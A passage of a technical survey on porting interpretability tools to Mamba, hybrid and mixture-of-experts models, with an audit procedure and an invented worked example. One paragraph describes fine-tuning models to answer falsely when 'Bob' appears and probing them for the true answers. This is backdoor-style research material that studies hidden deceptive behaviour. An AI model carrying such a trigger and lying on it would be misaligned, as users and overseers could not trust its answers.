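| Rollout | most relevant first | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Attribution with gradients | most relevant first | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Raw attention | least relevant first | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
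| Rollout | least relevant first | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Attribution with gradients | least relevant first | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

The gradient-based heatmaps looked less faithful on Mamba than on the transformer in both tests in the first table, but more faithful in both tests in the fuller one. Comparing the two Mamba columns is safer, because a transformer may lose accuracy at a different rate from Mamba regardless of what the heatmap shows.

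Adding only some of the missing parts can make the heatmaps worse. Wolf and colleagues measured how well the heatmaps overlapped with the outlines of objects. The complete table scored 62.5, and leaving out the SiLU lowered the score only to 62.4. The score fell to 55.8 without the gate and to 50.6 without the convolution. The state-space step alone scored 53.2, so a table with the gate but no convolution did worse than one with neither.

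Even the complete table describes only one input. Its entries depend on the tokens, so it doesn't show what the layer would do if a token changed. Frozen attention weights have the same limitation.

### Relevance propagation on Mamba

Relevance propagation faces the same missing parts from the other direction. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, checked each component for conservation and found three that break it:

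- **SiLU.** The repair holds σ(x) constant in x·σ(x), as relevance patching does with Φ(x) in GELU.
- **The state-space step.** A, B and C depend on the input, so the output doesn't scale in proportion to it. The repair holds all three constant.
- **The gate.** Gradient × input counts its product twice, as in a gated MLP. The repair holds half of the product constant, which has the same effect as the half-and-half rule.

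The MambaLRP paper compared attribution methods on a small vision Mamba by measuring the gap between removing the least relevant parts of the input first and removing the most relevant first. A larger gap means better attribution. Gradient × input scored −0.02, no better than random. A simple port that kept the transformer's normalization rule scored 2.55, attribution with the first attention-like table scored 2.68, and MambaLRP scored 4.72. MambaLRP scored 0.14 without the state-space repair, 4.02 without the gate repair, and 4.62 without the SiLU repair. The paper did not test the fuller attention table, so these results don't show whether that table or MambaLRP is better.

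If a full stop makes A very small, it erases the state left by earlier tokens and can change the output a great deal. MambaLRP assigns the full stop no relevance for this effect because it holds A, B and C constant. Similarly, freezing attention in a transformer gives a token no relevance for drawing attention away from another token.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to look for gender bias in models that guess a person's occupation from a short biography. For nurses, 5.8% of the most relevant words in Mamba-130M were gendered, compared with 24% in GPT-2. They conclude that Mamba depends less on such words than three transformers do. But one of the three, RoBERTa, had almost the same figure as Mamba, at 6%, and the transformer figures came from an earlier study. Their language models had at most 2.8 billion parameters.

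### Steering, the tuned lens and probes

Tools that read only the residual stream transferred more easily, because Mamba has one too. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of them on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent language model, and all three worked to some degree.

The first method, steering, averages the difference between activations on answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, then adds this difference to the residual stream. In Mamba 2.8b, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in BTLM-3b, a transformer with the same training data. Steering hardly changed sycophancy in either model. RWKV-v5 7b responded less than Llama 2 7b on some behaviours but more consistently across layers. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also worked. Steering the state and the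 residual stream together had only slightly more effect than steering either alone, perhaps because a change to the stream already alters the state.

The second was the tuned lens, which Paulo and colleagues trained on three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV-v4 3b. It predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, as it does on transformers. Mamba's early layers gave worse predictions than those of the other models and often decoded to the input token. They attribute this to Mamba's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which would mean that recurrence is not the cause.

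For the third, they fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice". They tested whether these probes could recover the true answers to hard "Bob" questions. The probes' average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on BTLM. (The main table gives 0.52 for one BTLM probe, but the results for the separate tasks average 0.71.) Scores varied widely between tasks. Most Mamba probes scored 0.97 or 0.98 on judging sentiment and about 0.5 on squaring numbers, and the BTLM probes showed the same pattern.

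The study therefore supports a fairly strong claim about these three tools on models with up to 7 billion parameters. It didn't cover circuits, where what happens inside each layer matters.

### Facts and circuits inside Mamba

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) repeated several well-known transformer experiments on Mamba-2.8b and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. Using activation patching on 400 facts, they found the important activations in similar places in both models. For a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", these activations are at the end of the name in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in later layers. A linear formula could reproduce more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

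In transformers, the MLP outputs matter at the end of the name but not at the end of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues found no part of Mamba that specializes in this way. ROME, which changes a fact by rewriting one MLP matrix, therefore had no obvious target in Mamba. They tried editing three matrices. Edits to each one worked in a range of layers, and edits to the layer's output projection worked best.

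In a transformer, researchers can block attention from one chosen token to another and see whether the answer changes. Sharma and colleagues couldn't do this in Mamba, because the convolution and the nonlinear function mix tokens before they enter the state. They could only replace a token's input with an average, which cuts that token off from every later token at once. The overall flow of information still looked similar to a transformer's, but they couldn't repeat the transformer finding about the special role of the last token.

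The convolution also changes which token positions researchers need to examine. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how Mamba-370m picks the right name in sentences about people giving each other things. Automatic circuit-finding tools produced sparse circuits, and several tests suggested that layer 39 is a bottleneck. In that layer, the convolution moves each name one token forward before the state-space step. The first attention-like table would therefore place the weight on the token after the name, and a heatmap drawn from it could highlight "and" instead of "Lucas".

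In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the choice of where to patch could have led to a false conclusion. The models read pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9" and then had to complete "C" with "3". After corrupting the key ("C"), the researchers restored the original vector at one position between the two layers. In the transformer, restoring the vector at the value ("3") raised the probability of the correct answer from about 5% to 100%. This is the usual sign of induction, in which a model first attaches each key to its value and then uses the key to look up the value. In Mamba, the same patch had no effect, and only restoring the vector at the final token helped.

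Arora and colleagues found what they count as a form of induction in Mamba, but only when they patched inside the layer. There, the convolution usually carried the key forward to the start of the next pair, and the state-space step then retrieved the value. On a second task, where keys and values weren't always adjacent, a Mamba without convolutions learned the transformer's two-layer method instead. These were tiny models trained only on artificial data. The result may not hold for Mamba-2, since *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) reports that it does much better than the original Mamba on a similar task with a state of the same size.

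### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Many recent models are hybrids, which keep some attention layers and make the rest recurrent. For studying how these models look things up in the prompt, there is some support for running attention tools on the attention layers and ignoring the others. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested whether retrieval depends exclusively on attention, and found that zeroing the attention heads' outputs eliminated retrieval.

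Ignoring a hybrid model's recurrent layers would miss other functions, such as controlling which language the model answers in. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 read a text, then kept either what attention had stored or the recurrent state. With only attention's memory, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at exact retrieval but answered in the right language only 1% of the time. With only the recurrent state, retrieval accuracy fell to zero, but the models mostly kept their ability to answer in the right language. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found a similar split in Qwen3.5: removing attention did more harm to answering questions from the text, while removing the recurrent layers did more harm to predicting ordinary text.

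Kale, Baser and Vishwanath show in *The Key Handoff* (2026) that recurrent layers also take part in retrieval. Their prompts need two steps. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model has to find "Alice" before it can find "garden". They copied the final token's vector from one story into another where Alice was somewhere else. If the model then gave Alice's location in the second story, the vector had contained "Alice" as a key for a further lookup, but if it gave her location in the first story, the vector had already contained the answer.

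In Nemotron-H, the key was strongest just before the last attention layer, which turned it into an answer. Recurrent layers had carried the key to that point, and swapping their outputs redirected part of the lookup to another person. Only four of the model's 52 layers use attention, so a tool applied only to those four would capture most of the final lookup but little of the processing that led up to it.

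A probe could still read "Alice" from the vector after that layer, but copying the vector no longer made the model look her up. This happened in all three hybrids where the last attention layer did most of the converting. The probe's success would have been misleading evidence that the model could still use the name.

Kale and colleagues then replaced the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with memory from a prompt where two people had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of the swapped location by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier results, because the models differed and the model's first choice usually stayed the same, so a test that counts correct answers could miss the effect. But it does rule out the claim that retrieval in hybrids always depends on attention alone.

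Architecture doesn't predict which hybrids do this. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 does, but the 12-billion-parameter model it was made from does not, and neither does a 47-billion-parameter Nemotron-H. The prompts were all generated lists of facts, so it is unknown how often recurrent layers retrieve anything in natural text.

### Averaging over tokens an expert never received

A mixture-of-experts layer leaves attention alone and splits the MLP into many experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the k with the highest scores:

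output = Σ p_e·E_e(x), summed over the selected experts

Here E_e(x) is the output of expert e and p_e is its routing weight. According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. Some models add shared experts that process every token.

A mixture-of-experts model doesn't compute activations for neurons in unselected experts. Code written for ordinary transformers requires a number for every token, and filling the gaps with zeros changes what an average measures. Suppose an expert receives 1 token in 16, and one of its neurons averages 4 on those tokens. Its average over all tokens is 0.25. A neuron that averages 0.6 on the tokens its expert receives would rank higher if that expert received half of all tokens, because its overall average would be 0.3. The average over all tokens mixes how strongly a neuron responds with how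 often the router selects its expert, so it is better to report the two separately.

Running every expert on every token is a worse way to fill in the missing activations. A neuron's highest activation might then come from a poem that the router always sends to other experts, so the neuron's label would describe something it never does when the model runs normally.

Even on the right tokens, activation size alone doesn't measure how much a neuron contributes. An activation of 10 with a routing weight of 0.05 contributes 0.5, while an activation of 2 with a weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) therefore scores each neuron by its activation, its expert's routing weight and the length of its output vector, and sets the routing weight to zero when the router doesn't select the expert. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) also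 includes routing weights when it measures how much a neuron contributes to a predicted token, and gives a weight of one to shared experts, which are always active.

These corrections matter most in models with very selective routing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, an average over all tokens would understate a typical neuron's strength by a factor of 16. Such models may also be the easiest to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) automatically labeled whole experts in three models, and most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Scores were highest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the most selective routing of the three, but the models also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that selective routing is the cause.

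### Holding the routing fixed

Attribution methods and patching experiments can go wrong in a different way if they keep the original choice of experts. Suppose the router scores expert A at 2.0 and expert B at 1.9 and selects only A, which adds 5 to the output. Removing a word lowers A's score to 1.8 and its contribution to 4. With the routing fixed, removing the word appears to lower the output by 1. In the real model, B now has the higher score, so the token goes to B, which adds −1, and the output falls by 6.

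Gradients hold the selection of experts fixed by default, because a tiny change to the input almost never changes which experts are selected. Fixed routing can be useful because it isolates what the selected experts do with a word. Running the experiment with both fixed and free routing separates that effect (−1) from the effect of switching experts (−5).

AttnLRP did much better than frozen attention on Mixtral 8x7b, a mixture-of-experts model. Routing may be part of the reason, but that comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to routing and how much to attention.

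## Auditing a tool before trusting its findings

Most of the failures described so far were found only because someone ran a separate check. The table arranges those checks into a procedure, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tool's assumptions | Conditions that always held on the original network | Assumptions nobody has noticed |
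| 2. Measure violations on the new model | Steps that discard a lot of data | Small losses that matter |
| 3. Run parity tests | Accidental changes to the model's computation | A tool that reads the wrong values |
| 4. Check promised identities | Layers the tool handles incorrectly | Correct totals with the wrong parts |
| 5. Put the altered activations back | Loss of information the model needs | Information the model also keeps elsewhere |
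| 6. Repeat with different preprocessing | Findings that depend on one choice | Errors common to every version |
| 7. Test random weights and known answers | Findings that don't depend on training, and mechanisms the tool can't find | Failures that occur only in large trained models |
| 8. Report the choices | Problems that a reader can spot | Versions the researcher tried and left out |

### Assumptions and violations

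A tool's paper usually states some of its assumptions, but the rest are often easier to find in its code. Any line that clips, slices, averages or rescales may contain one. For example, a line that drops the first token and averages the others assumes that only the first token is special. On a vision transformer with registers, it would silently average the registers in with the patches.

The next step is to measure how far the new model departs from each assumption at the layer the tool reads. For clipping, the most useful figure is the share of the total squared length that comes from negative entries. The most extreme values are also worth recording, since an average can hide them. A large share is a good reason to choose another method, though clipping may still do harm when the share is small.

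Suppose an activation is (10, 0.1) and the next layer multiplies it by the weights (0, 50). The output is 5, and all of it comes from the second coordinate, which accounts for only 0.01% of the vector's squared length. Deleting the first coordinate would remove the other 99.99% without changing the output.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show the same problem on a larger scale in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. Some directions appeared thousands of times as often as others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A rare direction contributes very little to the total variance, so an SAE can miss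 it and still explain almost as much.

### Parity tests

A parity test runs the same input through the original model and the instrumented one and compares the results. Small differences from rounding are normal. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical sizes for its own code. In 32-bit precision (float32) with the plain implementation of attention, the largest difference is usually below 0.00005, and 0.0001 or more is suspicious. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, differences up to 0.01 can be rounding error.

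A real bug, such as a normalization layer using the wrong ε, can produce a difference as small as one caused by rounding. To distinguish them, the guide recommends running both models again in float64, which stores about 16 significant digits instead of about 7. If a float32 difference of 3 × 10⁻⁴ came from rounding, it should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, to around 3 × 10⁻¹². If it stays near 3 × 10⁻⁴, the models are computing different things. However, a rounding difference might also persist if a model's code converts some values back to float32 internally.

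The TransformerLens guide suggests starting with a single token, since most bugs show up there. But a single token can't test how attention is distributed across tokens. The softmax has only one score, so the attention weight is 1 whatever the query and key contain. An error in rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position, would therefore have no effect until the input had a second token. The guide orders its list of common causes by frequency and puts this kind of error first, so longer inputs are worth testing too.

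When the outputs differ, comparing the residual streams layer by layer shows where the difference begins. If the models match only when weight processing is off, turning on its steps one at a time will identify the faulty one.

Even when outputs match, the tool may be reading the wrong values. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began returning a tensor (a block of numbers) instead of a tuple (a list) containing one. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

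Code written for the old format would take item 0 of a layer's output to get the activations for every text in the batch, but in the new format item 0 contains only the first text's activations. A script that added a steering vector to item 0 would therefore steer only one text in a batch of 32, and the average effect would look about 32 times too small. The model's ordinary predictions would not change, so a parity test on them would pass.

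The nnterp library gives the parts of different language models the same names, and it runs four tests whenever it loads a model:

1. Each part's output has the expected shape.
2. Attention weights add up to one.
3. Changing an activation changes the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality, which presumably means that no token starts to depend on later ones.

Dumas reports that the tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day, but calls them sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs can pass them. For example, an attention table with its heads in the wrong order would still have rows that sum to one.

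Some tests can't fail. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* warns against tests that replace part of the model with a stand-in and then check that the stand-in returns the value the test gave it. It also recommends checking several sizes of the same model, because some bugs appear only at certain sizes.

### Identities

Many tools promise that certain numbers will add up. Attribution scores should add up to the output, and LayerNorm breaks this for gradient × input. For a preprocessing step, the part it keeps and the part it removes should add up to the original activation:

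x = max(x, 0) + min(x, 0)

A researcher should work out what form the identity takes on the new architecture before testing it. For example, each row of a transformer's attention table adds up to one, but the rows of Mamba's attention-like table don't have to. A gap between the two sides of the identity may also have a harmless cause, such as a bias that receives no score.

### Putting altered activations back into the model

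A substitution test replaces a layer's activations with the preprocessed or reconstructed version, runs the rest of the model and measures the change in its predictions. A common summary compares the resulting loss with the loss after replacing the activations with zeros:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_substituted)/(L_zero − L_original)

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) words the definition the opposite way, as the share of the damage that remains.

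This score can look better than it should because replacing a whole layer with zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose the original loss is 3, zeros raise it to 12, and the substitution raises it to 3.9. The score is then 90%, but a rise of 0.9 is large for a language model. In the LayerNorm-removal experiments, the original GPT-2 Small's loss was only about 0.42 above GPT-2 XL's. It is better to report the losses along with the score.

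Interpreting a drop in performance also requires a matched control. Subtracting random vectors with the same norm as the removed part shows whether removing that part hurts performance more than an arbitrary change of the same size. Another option is to match the control on perplexity, as Kong and colleagues did.

Even with a control, the test can mislead by putting the model in states that real inputs never produce. Suppose two coordinates are always equal on real inputs, so a later neuron that computes ReLU(10·(x₂ − x₁)) never activates. If both coordinates are 2 and a researcher sets x₁ to 0, the neuron outputs 20. This may ruin the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses x₁. The researcher can avoid the problem by replacing both coordinates with their values from another input, since replacing x₁ alone would usually still leave them unequal.

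An audit can also wrongly suggest that a model doesn't use a component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a minimal example with two units, A and B, that both copy a yes-or-no input. The output is yes if either unit is yes. Setting only A or only B to no never changes the output, so testing each separately would suggest that the model uses neither. Setting A to yes when the input is no does change the output, so it helps to try several kinds of intervention. If a substitution leaves the predictions intact, the model can do without the removed information on those inputs, but it may still use that information when it is present.

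### Changing the preprocessing

Repeating an analysis with a different preprocessing step often takes little work, and the best alternatives discard different information from the original. Someone who clipped negative activations to zero could add a constant instead, or switch to semi-NMF. Another good test, for a residual stream, is to apply a random rotation to all the activations before clipping them. The rotation loses no information, but it changes what clipping removes. A concept that disappears under most rotations probably depended on the choice of coordinates. It could still be interesting, because some coordinates do have special roles, but that needs separate evidence.

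Agreement between versions is less convincing when they all leave out the same thing. If each one drops the class token, none of them can detect what it contains.

### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* popularized random weights as a control for heatmaps in 2018. The researchers took a trained Inception v3, a CNN, and replaced its weights with random ones block by block, starting at the output. A heatmap that hardly changes during this process can't reveal much about what the network learned.

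Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, did not. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* first reported that these heatmaps didn't depend on the weights. A correction published with the paper's code limits this claim to the higher layers, since randomizing the lower ones does distort the heatmap.

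Preprocessing changed the result for two other methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients. When the researchers took absolute values, the heatmaps still resembled the originals after several blocks had been randomized, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the outline of the object remains visible whatever the weights are. The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Heatmaps from both methods still traced the shape of the input, although many signs had changed.

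*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave gradients unmodified respond to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same test to HiT, a transformer-based classifier, and the heatmaps changed considerably. They were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation, so the choice of similarity measure matters here too.

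### Sparse autoencoders and random weights

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which marked tokens activated the feature. In many settings, its scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance in a separate control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

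Features from the random copies often responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "small", which makes them easy to describe. A measure of how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens did separate the models, increasing with depth in trained models but staying lower in the random copies. Earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess models had found a clear advantage for trained networks, so the problem doesn't affect every setting equally. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't evidence that SAEs have learned something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

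Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. On Gemma-2-2B, their baselines scored close to ordinary SAEs on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), classification from individual features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

The closest matches seem to come from a baseline that is only partly random. Each feature started in a random direction but could move until its cosine with that direction fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a cosine of about 0.6 with some useful direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so these features could learn a great deal. When the directions were fixed, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, so these two measures can distinguish learned directions from random ones. Classification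 from individual features mostly can't make that distinction, since both versions of the baseline scored 0.70 at one setting.

### A statistical test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability needs similar tests for false discoveries, and proposes running the whole analysis again on B randomized networks:

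p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In one experiment, probes predicting the sentiment of film reviews from BERT beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. A third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The word embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 when the embeddings were passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. A probe's total accuracy would not have separated what those layers added from what was already in the embeddings.

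### Objections to random-weight tests

One objection to testing a tool on a random network is that the network still preserves much of its input. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be describing that simple computation correctly. A failed test therefore doesn't prove the SAE's description wrong, but it is still useful for checking claims about what a network learned. Researchers can also randomize only part of the network. Keeping the embeddings tests what the layers add, while randomizing a single block tests whether that block matters.

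*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original sanity-check results depend on the data. It tested heatmaps on images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed, highlighting the right object for the trained network and giving a visibly different map for a random network. The method's earlier failure may therefore be partly due to photographs in which one object dominates. But the original result still matters to anyone who wants to explain predictions on ordinary photographs, because they need the method to pass on those images.

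Passing is weak evidence that a tool can be trusted. A tool that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because the noise would change when the weights did.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the better methods others would prefer to more statistics are themselves statistical fixes, such as limits on how much a probe can learn. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them. Compute is a poor reason to skip the test on an existing model, since some randomized versions need one forward pass or less.

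### Models with a known answer

Researchers can test a tool on a random network to catch empty findings, but to check that its findings are correct, they need a network whose mechanism they already know.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers for auditing interpretability tools. They assigned each step of a simple program to particular attention heads or MLPs. During training, they swapped the activations of those parts between two inputs and penalized the transformer unless its output changed as the program's would. They also swapped the activations of the remaining parts and penalized any change in the output. Without this second penalty, supposedly irrelevant parts still affected the output.

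They then tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did better than Subnetwork Probing, which learns what to keep by gradient descent (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison of the two on circuits that people had found by hand was inconclusive. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

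The benchmark also shows that the replacement value can affect the result of a substitution test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components in the planted circuit affected the output. When they used zeros, components outside it seemed to matter too. This may mean that zeros push the models into unnatural states, or that the planted circuits aren't quite the whole mechanism.

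An obvious objection to InterpBench is that its models are tiny and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues reply that the benchmark is a worst-case test, because a method that fails on it won't give faithful results on a large model. That claim is too strong, because a gradient-based tool could fail on InterpBench and still work on an ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues also found that their models had unusually small gradients, possibly because of the training method, and this may have put gradient-based tools at a disadvantage.

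Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, calibrated a method that estimates whether two networks use the same algorithm. Before applying it to real models, they tested it on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10 and made 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms based on sorting averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the two based on counting. On a name-prediction task, the method then gave high scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and an average of 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits.

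The known answer used to test a ported tool should include whatever violates the tool's assumptions. For example, researchers can't test the effect of clipping negative activations on a planted network that has only non-negative ones.

### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating which behaviour and inputs an explanation covers, what form it could take, how much it fails to explain, and which alternatives remain. For a ported tool, readers also need the exact preprocessing formula, the layer and tokens it was applied to, the share of the data it removed, and the software versions. Researchers should report how many variants of the analysis they tried. Nishankar and colleagues plan to release their configuration files and per-image results, which would let others repeat the analysis with different choices.

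### A worked audit of clipping before NMF

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a vision transformer recognizes fire engines. The plan is to clip the patch tokens after layer 8 of 12 and run NMF with ten concepts. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** The first run suggests five claims:

- The layer contains a concept for ladders.
- The ladder concept raises the score for "fire engine".
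- The model has learned a concept for red paint.
- The ten concepts explain 90% of the layer's activity.
- The layer has no concept for smoke.

The method assumes that activations are non-negative, that zero means absence, that each token describes its own patch, and that the class token can be ignored. On 1,000 photographs, 49% of the entries are negative, and they account for 46% of the squared length. Clipping them to zero leaves 54%. The 90% figure compares the reconstruction with the clipped data, so it overstates the fit to the original activations. The true figure is at most about 49% (90% of 54%), because a non-negative reconstruction never reduces the error on a negative entry.

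The parity test passes, with a largest difference of 2 × 10⁻⁵ in float32 and about 10⁻¹³ in float64. Adding a vector where the tool reads activations changes the prediction, so the tool is connected to the right part of the model. The kept and removed parts also add up to the original.

The researcher next runs the substitution test. The model recognizes 94% of the fire engines with its original activations, 35% with clipped ones, and 81% when random vectors of the same length as the removed part are subtracted instead. But the model never produces clipped activations itself, so the researcher tries a gentler change and replaces each negative entry with a negative value of the same coordinate from another patch. Accuracy is then 62%, compared with 60% when the positive entries are replaced in the same way. The combinations are still artificial, but the model appears to rely on both signs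 about equally.

The researcher then rotates the activations at random before clipping, and repeats this 20 times. The ladder concept reappears in 18 runs and the red-paint concept in 17. Semi-NMF on the original activations finds both, along with a clear concept for smoke.

The random-weight test compares the trained model with 99 copies that keep its patch embeddings but have random layers. Each copy's ladder concept is the one that best overlaps hand-drawn outlines of ladders. No copy's ladder concept overlaps the outlines as well as the trained model's, so p = 1/100 = 0.01. For red paint, 31 copies do at least as well as the trained model, so p = 32/100 = 0.32. Color is already present in the pixels, and random layers preserve enough of it for NMF to find.

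The known-answer test uses artificial activations with ten planted concepts, five mostly positive and five mostly negative. Clipped NMF recovers all five mostly positive concepts but only one of the mostly negative ones, so its failure to find a concept is very weak evidence that the concept is absent.

To test the claim about the score, the researcher subtracts the ladder direction from the original, unclipped activations. The score for "fire engine" falls by 1.9, compared with 0.2 for random directions of the same length. These results lead to the following decisions:

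| Original claim | What the researcher may report |
|---|---|
| The layer contains a concept for ladders | Keep the claim |
| The ladder concept raises the score | Removing this direction lowers the score on these photographs |
| The model has learned a concept for red paint | The layer contains information about red paint, which may come straight from the pixels |
| The concepts explain 90% of the layer's activity | They explain at most 49% of its squared length |
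| The layer has no concept for smoke | Drop the claim |

The researcher should also use semi-NMF for the final analysis, since it found everything the clipped version did and caught the mistake about smoke.
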